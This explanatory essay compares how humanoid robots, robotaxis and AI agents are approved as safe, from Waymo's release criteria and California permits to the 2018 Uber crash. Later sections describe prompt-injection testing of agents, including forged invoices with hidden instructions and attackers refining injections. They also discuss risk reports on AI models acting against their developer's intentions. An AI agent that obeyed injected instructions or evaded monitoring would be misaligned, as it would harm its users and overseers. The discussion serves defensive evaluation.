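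The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Anyone who modifies a machine, including its software, in a way the manufacturer didn't plan will take on the manufacturer's legal duties for the change if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk to the point where the machine needs new protective measures. A routine update wouldn't count. An outside body will have to assess certain safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. A humanoid robot that uses a learned system to detect people might fall under that rule, depending on whether regulators consider the system self-evolving once its maker has frozen it for release.

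### Humanoids at work in late 2026

Nobody has a firm count of working humanoids. eWeek's *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year* reports that roughly 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, who estimated that about 20,000 were installed that year but thought only a few thousand were doing real work and most of the others were bought for entertainment. It also compares what Agility and its customers have disclosed.

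The evidence is best for Digit, made by Agility. GXO (2024) announced a multi-year agreement after a pilot in late 2023, and the robots have worked since then at its warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where they lift plastic totes off wheeled mobile robots and put them on conveyors. In November 2025, Agility announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there, as Robotics and Automation News reported. GXO, a customer with its own reputation at stake, confirmed the number in October 2026 and plans to put Digit into two more warehouses in early 2027.

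If the robots worked from the June 2024 agreement until November 2025, 100,000 totes come to only about 200 a day for the whole site. A person moving three a minute would finish that in just over an hour. Digit may have been much faster than this while it was running and idle the rest of the time, but neither company has published its hours or rate. Agility reports about 98% accuracy at GXO "while on-task", which excludes the time when Digit wasn't on task. GXO's chief executive has also acknowledged that the company hasn't yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects to wait a couple of years for one.

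Even the number of robots can be uncertain. Agility counts eight of its Digit robots at the American plants of the parts maker Schaeffler, but Schaeffler counts three. Agility also lists three at GXO. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary contracted for seven, and three of those were being deployed as of April 2026. Agility counts nine customer facilities in all. It has orders for 1,000 Digit 5 robots, but the orders come from a single customer with ties to the company and depend on the robots meeting set milestones.

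Figure, a Californian company, tested its Figure 02 robot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture. In its November 2025 account of the trial, *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, Figure reported more than 90,000 parts loaded and 1,250 hours of running time over eleven months, with ten-hour shifts on weekdays. The running time equals 125 full shifts, or about half a year's work for one robot. This is consistent with BMW's statement to Fortune in April 2025 that a single robot was working at any one time. Figure aimed for zero human interventions per shift but didn't publish how many there were. It has since retired that model, so the completed trial doesn't show how many robots work at BMW today.

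The Norwegian-American company 1X has gone straight to the home market. Its robot NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reports 10,000 preorders in five days. In April 2026, 1X was giving the first production robots to its own staff to test at home, and it promised to start shipping to customers before the end of the year. There doesn't seem to be a public count of delivered robots.

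| | Digit at GXO | Figure 02 at BMW | NEO in homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of robots | 3, by Agility's count | 1 at a time in early 2025, according to BMW | 10,000 preordered; deliveries unpublished |
| Separation from people | Physical barriers | Unpublished | None |
| Tasks | Moving totes to conveyors | Loading metal parts for welding | Household chores |
| Share of work done remotely | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished, but substantial at first |
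| Evidence from outside the maker | GXO confirms the site and the tote count | BMW confirmed the trial | Press demonstrations |

None of the three companies has published how much of its robots' work depends on a person, which would be the most useful number for judging whether a robot is ready for less supervision. Promotional videos don't help much. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from several robot makers in October and found that only three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was acting autonomously. For five others, neither the video nor its page stated whether a person was in control.

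### A remote operator in the living room

Someone from 1X will often operate the company's NEO robot remotely in customers' homes. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) describes a robot on sale that is controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. For cars, this would be called remote driving. 1X uses the sessions to do chores that the robot can't yet do and to collect training data, so customers who accept more remote operation also provide more of the data used to reduce it.

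Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, notes doubts about privacy. A Particle News summary lists 1X's responses: the owner has to authorize a session, the software blurs people in the operator's view, and the owner can mark parts of the home as off limits.

These controls are sensible, but they protect the owner better than they protect guests, children and cleaners, who didn't authorize anything. Blurring faces doesn't hide a letter on the kitchen table or the label on a medicine bottle, and the operator may need to read that label to put the bottle away. Safety also conflicts with privacy here, because someone moving a robot past a toddler needs to see exactly where the toddler's hands are.

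A household also has no integrator to study the floor, the people and the tasks before the robot runs at full speed, as a factory does. Homes have stairs, pets and loose rugs, and they change daily. NEO's design reduces some of the risk. The robot has a soft body, moves slowly and weighs about 30 kilograms, less than a quarter of Digit 5's weight, so a fall or a collision would do less damage. Testing in employees' homes first is also a real stage, but employees know what the robot can't do and whom to call, and their homes can't show how a family outside the company will use it. Agility has chosen the slower route, and its chief business officer believes that robots will reach homes by way of industry.

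### Who gets hurt, and when

Conventional robots have been in factories long enough to leave a record of deaths and injuries. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Layne searched the national census of workplace deaths and found 41 involving robots over 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of these deaths. In 78%, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of those workers were maintaining the robot.

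*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 from the reports American employers must file when a worker is hospitalized or loses an eye or part of a limb. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and most of the injuries were amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots, which mainly broke legs and feet. Humanoids could cause both kinds of injury, because they move around like mobile robots and can reach head height like a stationary arm.

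Korea has recorded far more cases. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. The higher count doesn't show that Korean robots are more dangerous than American ones, because Korea has a great many robots for its size, and the American reports include only the most serious injuries and leave out the states that run their own safety agencies.

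These studies of maintenance deaths suggest that safeguards for normal production give little protection to somebody who has to go past them to fix the machine. A commissioning test that covers only normal production therefore misses some of the most dangerous work. The studies can't show how many deaths a fence prevents, because none of them compares fenced cells with unfenced ones or divides the injuries by hours of exposure. The people who died often had a reason to be inside the fence, which could be because fences protect everyone else or because robots are most dangerous to whoever spends the most time close to them.

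The records contain almost nothing about humanoids because there were so few in these years. A low injury count from today's fenced robots would also be a poor predictor of injuries from unfenced robots.

### Commissioning a software agent

Approving each installation would also work well for software agents. An AI model resembles the incomplete machine in Part 1 of ISO 10218. Only the customer knows whether the agent will have access to the payroll system and whether that system accepts changes without a second signature.

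An accounting firm that wants an agent to pay invoices could follow the same order as the foundry. It would list the accounts and people the agent can affect, then remove any access the agent doesn't need before relying on filters or warnings. The first test would use a copy of the books with invented suppliers, including a forged invoice with hidden instructions. The second would use the real accounts, with a low payment limit and a person approving each transfer. At handover, the firm would give a named employee a list of everything the agent can reach and the authority to shut it off. The firm should also test what happens during repairs, when a technician might bypass the limits on the agent's access by giving it administrator rights to fix a broken connection.

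For a software agent, the equivalent of the separation distance is the number of actions it can take before somebody notices a problem and stops it, which is its speed multiplied by the time this takes. At six actions a minute, with a person checking every ten minutes, up to 60 actions could go wrong between checks. If the developer switches to a model that works three times as fast, up to 180 could. As with the heavier gripper, the change makes the existing safeguard inadequate even though nobody has altered it.

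Renewed validation after changes is therefore at least as important for agents as for robots, and it is harder to arrange. A foundry knows when it has changed a gripper, but an agent's developer can change the model remotely, and the customer may not find out until the agent behaves differently. To rerun their acceptance tests before switching, customers would need developers to announce changes in advance and keep the old version available in the meantime. Repeating the tests is cheaper for agents, since a firm can store its forged test invoices and rerun them overnight, while a foundry would need a press and a tonne of hot castings each time.

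The amount of work involved limits how far the practice can spread. A factory can justify weeks of engineering for a cell that will run for ten years. Someone who installs an agent on a laptop in an afternoon won't write a risk assessment, and a family won't commission its NEO robot. By the logic of ISO 10218, the person installing the agent would be the integrator and have all of an integrator's duties, but assigning those duties is unlikely to achieve much. For such users, the developer would have to do the integrator's work beforehand by offering a few ready-made set-ups with narrow access, testing each as a whole, and requiring users to choose any wider access deliberately.

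## Deciding that a release is ready

A factory can refuse to accept a robot cell that fails its acceptance test. Robotaxi companies mostly run their own cars, so they have no customer who can refuse a release in this way. Their managers decide whether new driving software is fit to carry passengers, and in California a state agency must also approve a service before it starts. Developers of AI agents also decide whether their own products are ready, but the outside checks on them are newer and far less settled.

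### What counts as safe enough

No company can promise that its cars will never hurt anyone. Industry standards therefore define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo uses this definition. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and it becomes unreasonable when people would judge it "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts".

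An engineer can't test a car against societal moral concepts, so the company breaks the goal into acceptance criteria. Each criterion has a validation target, a value that the results must meet. A criterion might be that the cars injure people less often than human drivers do, with a target of a maximum number of injury crashes per million miles.

Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on where and how widely the company uses the car. Waymo considers the vehicle and its software, the operational design domain, the cities and the size of the fleet. Software that is acceptable in a hundred cars in Phoenix could be unacceptable in a thousand cars in a foggier city.

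### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before a release. All nine authors work for the company.

The list starts with engineering groundwork. For system safety, engineers look for everything that could cause harm, estimate how likely each cause is and how bad the worst plausible result would be, and add safeguards wherever the estimated risk exceeds a target. For cybersecurity, they weigh the difficulty of an attack against the damage it could do. For verification and validation, they check that the system passes a test for each written requirement. If a requirement has no passing test, they assess the danger and track anything they rate above "very low".

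Four criteria are about crashes. In collision avoidance testing, Waymo runs its software through conflicts started by another road user, like a car pulling out, and compares the results with a behavioural benchmark, such as a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the danger. That is a higher standard than an average driver. Each group of scenarios has its own passing score, so good results with other cars can't make up for poor results with cyclists.

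To predict collision risk, Waymo estimates crashes per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with a human benchmark. It combines real crashes and near misses with simulations of how events could have turned out. The near misses and simulations matter during testing because when a safety driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, the crash record doesn't show the fault that nearly caused it. Reviewers also check whether the new version does worse than the last one.

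A separate criterion covers pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. Another covers situations likely to cause severe injury. For this one, reviewers also look at how often engineers discover new kinds of situations. If engineers are still finding one every week, the list of known situations is probably far from complete.

Waymo also assesses how its cars behave in ordinary traffic. It looks at impeded progress, which covers cars that stop where they shouldn't, drive too slowly or need someone to retrieve them. Engineers also turn traffic law into testable requirements and measure how often the software breaks them.

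The last three criteria deal with problems already found. Engineers grade each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, set deadlines for resolving the more serious risks, and monitor cars in service for new risks. The monitoring team can have all or part of the service suspended.

Even a list this broad depends on what its targets measure. Waymo already had a criterion for stranded cars when the December 2025 blackout left many of them stuck in San Francisco. Such targets are typically rates, such as strandings per million miles, and an average can stay low for months before one power cut stops most of a fleet. Waymo's existing criterion on traffic law also covered the school-bus fault behind that month's recall.

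### Who signs off

Each criterion has an expert owner, who writes and presents a report on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior leaders reads the twelve reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board makes the decision. The Board also approves the targets before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them after a bad result.

The Board weighs the results together rather than adding them up into a score. Favarò and colleagues say nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number. No criterion outranks the others, and missing one target doesn't automatically stop a release, although single events have blocked releases and restricted services in the past. Experts can therefore recognize that a missed target is trivial, or that several near misses add up to something serious. But managers under pressure to launch could also explain a failure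 away, and an outsider couldn't tell this from a sound judgment.

Approval usually comes with conditions. The Board can exclude the hardest circumstances, such as denser fog, from the approval and set a schedule for bringing the software to more cars. It can also cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage among cities according to how well the company knows each one.

Suppose a new version has a hidden fault that injures someone about once in 10 million miles. If the Board caps the first stage at 1 million miles, the fault has roughly a 10% chance of injuring anyone before the next decision.

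Waymo does full reviews of new areas, new vehicles and software updates that are relevant to safety. Waymo itself decides which updates are relevant. It can add special reviews for large changes, such as a new set of sensors, and it separately checks whether its support staff are ready, for example before cars start using freeways.

Waymo judges itself throughout. The people who write its safety case are independent of those who run the tests, and another reviewer checks for bias, but they all work for Waymo. The 2025 paper also gives no numerical targets. It calls for industry and regulators to agree on metrics first and minimum values later, which is a reasonable plan for a standard. Until then, outsiders can see what Waymo assesses before a release, but they can't tell what results would stop it.

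### California's permits

In California, a company also needs the state's approval to deploy self-driving vehicles commercially. Under rules the California DMV adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and heavy ones 500,000. The law firm Covington puts the totals before driverless deployment at 100,000 and 1 million miles.

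Companies with light vehicles must drive all their required miles in California, because streets in places like San Francisco are complex. In each phase, truck makers can drive up to 400,000 of their 500,000 required miles outside California, on comparable roads.

According to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the department took the minimum distance for light vehicles from the testing records of companies whose driverless permits it had already approved, and the minimum for trucks from fleets in other states. It regards these distances as enough experience to apply, and judges each application as a whole. The minimum is therefore based on what earlier applicants had done, not on a calculation of the distance that would prove a car safe.

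The manufacturer also has to describe its safety case, including how it covers hardware and software failures, situations that the system may handle badly even when nothing is broken, AI safety, cybersecurity and daily operations. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies explain how their evidence supports the argument but don't have to submit all the evidence, since it may be long and highly technical. The department can ask for more and bring in outside experts.

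For a deployment permit, the department must be satisfied that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. As Covington points out, the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", so officials have a lot of discretion. If the department refuses a permit, it must do so in writing, and the company then has 60 days to request a hearing, though the hearing officer is the department's own director or someone the director appoints.

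The California DMV doesn't require fresh approval for new driving software, so a company can replace the software in every car without a new permit, as long as the permitted conditions stay the same. This means that only the company itself reviews most software updates before release. The department had proposed that companies submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change, but it dropped the idea after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and the work burdensome.

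### Self-certification and the Cybercab

The federal government doesn't issue permits of this kind. A manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, can investigate afterwards. Those standards mainly cover equipment and crash protection, and a car can meet them without proof that its software drives well. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has also encouraged companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, but it doesn't approve or comment on them. Covington says they have tended to be high-level descriptions of the product.

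Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or conventional mirrors, followed a different order of steps from California's. Tesla certified the car and put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The query covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification.

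NHTSA particularly wants to know how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab. A manufacturer might argue, for instance, that a requirement for a control is irrelevant to a car without that control. This may be correct, but under self-certification the manufacturer decides first, and the agency examines the decision when the cars are already carrying passengers. Opening an audit query doesn't mean NHTSA has found a violation.

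Self-certification is faster and cheaper than a permit, and the risk is small while the fleet is small. Tesla has told the agency that it will add vehicles and locations gradually, so the longer the audit takes, the more cars an adverse finding would affect. California has part of the same problem, because it accepts a manufacturer's certification that a car without manual controls meets the federal standards.

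### What crash-free miles can prove

Driving fifty thousand miles without injuring anyone is weak evidence that a self-driving car is safe. An average American drives that far in about four years, and most people injure no one in that time.

Waymo's published comparison with human drivers provides a benchmark. The company calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over about 270 million rider-only miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Human drivers would therefore have had about 1,026 injury crashes (841 ÷ 0.82), or about 3.8 per million miles.

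At the human rate of 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, a test fleet would average 0.19 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. About 83% of fleets exactly as safe as human drivers would have none, and so would about 39% of fleets that crashed five times as often.

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. A system with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. If the system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

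Each mile can count as a trial:

| Miles without an injury crash | Upper bound per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 60 | 16 times as high |
| 100,000 | 30 | 8 times as high |
| 500,000 | 6 | 1.6 times as high |
| 790,000 | 3.8 | Equal |

A company would thus need about 790,000 crash-free miles to show a rate below the human one, which is nearly 16 times California's minimum for each phase. The last two rows aren't enough to judge trucks, which drive mostly on freeways. Crashes are rarer there per mile, so the human rate is lower and the distance needed is longer.

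A car that crashed 82% less often than human drivers could still fail this test, because it would have about a 42% chance of at least one injury crash in 790,000 miles. After one crash, the company would need about 1.25 million miles in total to make the same claim. Miles driven with a safety driver aboard are even weaker evidence, because they measure how safe the car and the driver are together.

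Deaths are so rare that measuring their rate by test driving is impractical. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

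The mileage in Waymo's comparison is only now close to 275 million, and the company has changed its software many times over those miles. No company could collect that much evidence before its first release, so Waymo relies heavily on simulations, and on near misses and less serious crashes, which happen often enough to count. This method works only if these events are a good guide to rare, more serious crashes.

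### How AI developers decide

AI developers often set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might test whether a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If it could, the developer would restrict access or add filters before release.

A self-driving car is released after tests show that it can drive, but a model passes a dangerous-capability test most easily when it lacks the capability being tested. A model could be far below every dangerous-capability threshold and still delete a customer's files, so these thresholds are a poor measure of whether an agent is ready for ordinary work.

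Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document describing the model's tests and results. System cards often contain more test results than Waymo publishes about its reviews, but readers can't always tell which results would have stopped the release.

A risk report also argues that the remaining danger is acceptable, so it is closer to a safety case. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. They judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. People were already using the models covered by the report, so the reviewers weren't deciding whether to release them.

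Timing was also a problem with a later report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version, with access to unredacted text, and published its assessment on 12 March. Nine days before publication, Anthropic had sent METR a revised version, which needed a second review.

Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. METR based this mostly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

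An argument that a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe holds only temporarily. It weakens with each more capable model, even if nothing else changes, whereas a good safeguard might still work on the next one.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the best argument for giving outside reviewers confidential access. However, METR cannot block a release, and Anthropic decides what to do with its criticism.

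### The US government's access before release

The US government gained a more direct role in June 2026, when an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let it examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it doesn't create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

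An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the result as a licensing system in practice, with many questions still open (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). The government can dispute that description by citing the order's wording and companies' voluntary participation, but a company that has seen a competitor lose two products for almost three weeks may not feel free to decline.

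The withdrawal showed that somebody outside the company can stop a model, which METR can't do. But a release gate also needs known criteria, and this one lacks them. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. California's standard is vague too, but a car company knows the minimum mileage, what to put in its application and how to contest a refusal. Without comparable rules, an AI developer can't prepare properly, and the public can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

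The framework also applies to models, so it doesn't settle whether a particular agent built on one is ready.

### Why attack tests prove less than miles

Developers can also apply the 3/*n* rule to agents. Suppose a developer tries 123 prompt injections on a browser agent, the number Anthropic used in an early test of Claude for Chrome, and none succeeds. The upper bound on the success rate is then 3 ÷ 123, or about 2.4%.

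Even a low success rate matters when an agent has many users. If a million people each gave the agent ten tasks a day, it would encounter 1,000 injections a day at the rate assumed earlier, one per 10,000 tasks. With a 2.4% success rate, about 24 injections a day would succeed. The clean test doesn't show that this will happen, but it can't rule it out.

The bound also assumes that the 123 attacks are independent. If they are variations on 30 basic tricks, and an agent that resists one version of a trick usually resists the others, the attacks count as only about 30 trials, and the bound rises to around 10%.

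Attackers cause a deeper problem because they look for failures on purpose. Someone writing a prompt injection can buy access to the agent, try an attack in private, see why it failed and change it, whereas other drivers don't normally study Waymo's software to find a manoeuvre that will make it crash. By the same calculation the developer used, an attacker with a 2.4% chance of success each time would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 123 attempts, even without learning anything between them. An attacker who finds a text that works can then put it on thousands of web pages.

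A clean test therefore gives a bound only for attacks like those in the test, not for methods invented later. To learn more, the developer needs skilled people or other agents who keep adapting their attacks to the defences, and even then the result depends on their skill and persistence.

Frequent model changes weaken the counts further, because the tests were run on the old model. Waymo has the same problem and uses data from earlier software only where it considers the behaviour still relevant. Agent developers can easily rerun old attacks, but if they have spent months fixing the agent's responses to those attacks, a perfect score mainly shows that the fixes worked. They also need new attacks that nobody used during development.

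Agents have a statistical advantage over cars because popular products complete millions of tasks quickly. A developer could gather enough trials within days to measure even a rare failure, if it could recognize the failures. An injury crash is hard to miss, but a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed for a year. If staff detect only one failure in ten, a record of *n* tasks with no detected failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 30/*n*, rather than the 3/*n* it would give if they detected every failure.

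### What a safety case adds

A safety case can reduce how much depends on weak statistics, but it can't make them stronger. For the accounting firm that wants an agent to pay invoices, one possible claim is that the agent will ignore hidden instructions in an invoice. The evidence would be attack tests, which have all the problems just described.

A better claim is that the agent can't pay anyone who isn't already on the firm's list of suppliers. The argument is that the bank, which the agent doesn't control, rejects all other payments, and the agent has no password for changing the list. The firm can test both facts directly, and again after every update. A cleverer injection wouldn't help an attacker much, because the limit doesn't depend on how the agent reads the invoice.

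The agent could still pay a real supplier twice, or pay a forged invoice that uses a real supplier's name. Writing the argument down makes such gaps easier to see, so the firm can add a payment limit or a human check where needed. A test score alone wouldn't show which part of the system provides the protection.

Critics of safety cases usually argue that people who want to release a product will look for evidence in its favour. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this danger of confirmation bias in their 2023 paper. To counter it, Waymo examines the logic of the argument separately from the quality of the evidence, and has people outside the testing teams write the case. Publishing the approach also helps, but outsiders would need the evidence too to tell whether a particular case was sound. METR's October review shows how much access to the evidence can change an assessment.

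### A release gate for agents

Much of Waymo's internal process would work for a software agent with little change. A developer could set its targets before testing, name an owner for each one, and give the final decision to people who don't lose a bonus if the launch is delayed. It could approve a release for a limited number of tasks and allot a smaller share of them to customers whose systems it knows least. Software updates should go through the same approval process, including those that only change the model behind a familiar product.

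Requiring a minimum amount of experience would also be useful, as long as nobody mistakes it for proof of safety. A developer might have to complete a set number of supervised task-hours before letting an agent work unsupervised on the same kind of task. This would keep out products that had barely been tried, much as California's mileage requirement does. It would offer little protection against attackers, so the developer would also need strict limits on access and ongoing attack tests.

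Requiring a regulator's approval before release is harder for software agents than for robotaxis because there is no agreed standard of comparison. Robotaxi regulators can at least use human crash rates. A firm that automates its invoices can compare the agent's errors, such as duplicate payments, with those of its own clerks. But no single human record covers all the work a general-purpose agent might do, so a regulator would have to start with a few common and risky uses, such as moving money or changing medical records, and set a standard for each.

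## Supervising on the spot, and removing the supervisor

In the first phase of testing, California requires a safety driver, who protects the public while the software still makes mistakes. The company removes the driver once mistakes are rare enough. But people pay less attention to a machine that rarely makes mistakes, so this protection weakens as the software improves. Users who approve a coding agent's actions have the same problem.

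### What a safety driver does

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, examined the supervising driver's job after an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's drivers had to watch both the road and the driving system, with their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. They also had to label unusual events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road.

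Training took at least three weeks. New drivers began with company policy and ordinary driving, then moved to a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for jaywalkers. They also learned the system's limits and had to pass a written test and a driving test. In the last week they worked on public roads beside a mentor, who could approve them or ask for more training.

Uber banned phones at the wheel and put a camera in each car facing the driver. Supervisors rarely watched the video, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even with so few checks, they found 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and fired nine.

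### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars approached a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and the cabin video:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 45 mph | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
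| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve, with the woman in clear view | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and holds back the brakes for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.02 | About to hit the woman at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The system kept changing its classification of the woman, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never predicted her path. It held back the brakes for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the driver time to take over. By the time that second had passed, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other, which left the driver as the last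 protection. In Volvo's simulations, the built-in braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

The driver was streaming a television show and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Transport Topics reports from the NTSB's board meeting that the driver looked down 23 times in the final three minutes. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

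Uber had never reprimanded the driver and had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017. She had completed the 11.2-mile test loop 73 times with the system driving, or about 820 miles, and Uber's fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB attributes the lapse to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully when it seldom fails. Researchers have also found this tendency in aviation and air traffic control.

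A driver's complacency can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of them, so one gets through every 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the software so that the car makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only 90%. One mistake still gets through every 100,000 miles. A company that counts only crashes would see no change and wouldn't know why.

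About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The tablet had made labelling simpler, and smaller crews let the company run more cars. The change also removed someone who could have spotted the woman or told the driver to put the phone away. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it brought back the second person and cut time in the driver's seat from as much as ten hours per shift to four. It also fitted a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

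The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak oversight as a contributing factor. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, calls this surprising because the NTSB itself accepts that people are very poor at monitoring automation. The driver chose to watch a show, but Uber had already caught 18 others breaking the phone rule, so it had reason to expect that somebody would be looking down when the system failed.

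### Tesla's monitors in Austin

Tesla removed its supervisors in small steps but published little about its reasons for each step. Basenor's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year*, a vendor's blog post, dates the Austin launch to 22 June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. Andrew Hawkins of The Verge writes that these monitors had a kill switch, while those in San Francisco sat in the driver's seat. A monitor in the passenger seat can stop the car but is badly placed to steer it out of danger.

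A month after the launch, Fortune (2025) described a near-accident in which a robotaxi drove towards an oncoming train. Elias Martinez, who hosts a project that tracks Tesla's driving software, argued that the cars were nowhere near safe enough to go without monitors.

In December 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company was testing cars with nobody inside. Passengers began riding without a safety monitor in the car on 22 January 2026. Tesla's head of AI said only "a few" cars were involved, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* adds that a second vehicle accompanied the early rides, so the monitor had moved to another car. On 3 June, Tesla announced unsupervised service across the Austin area. At the time, an outside tracker could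 find only about 20 such cars.

The best evidence that Tesla had removed the monitors came in August. Ethan McKanna, who runs the crowdsourced Robotaxi Tracker, told The Verge that all 170 Austin rides it had logged over two weeks, in 54 cars, had no monitor aboard. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* notes that McKanna had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team. Part of the apparent growth in cars without monitors came from the tracker's delay in registering cars that had already lost them.

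The 170 rides weren't a random sample, since the tracker relies mainly on people who use its app. If they had been, the 3/*n* rule would put the share of rides with a monitor below about 1.8%. McKanna also found that cars once listed as supervised were now running without monitors, and riders on Reddit and X described the same change, so the shift in Austin was probably real. Remote staff could still be helping the cars, though, and Tesla doesn't disclose how often they step in.

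Tesla doesn't appear to have published any criteria for removing the monitors. In July 2026 it told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", but it didn't define "notable". Even if the phrase meant no injuries, the record would be weak evidence of safety. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, drivers would average about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance and would have none about 24% of the time. Data on how often the monitors used the kill switch, and what would have happened if they hadn't, would be much more informative. Electrek notes that Tesla also redacts the descriptions in its federal crash reports.

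In mid-August, a passenger filmed a Tesla operating without a monitor as it crept towards a line of plastic posts, reversed, tried again and drove through them. The posts had been there since at least February 2024. Nobody was hurt, but a monitor would have had time to stop the car between the two attempts.

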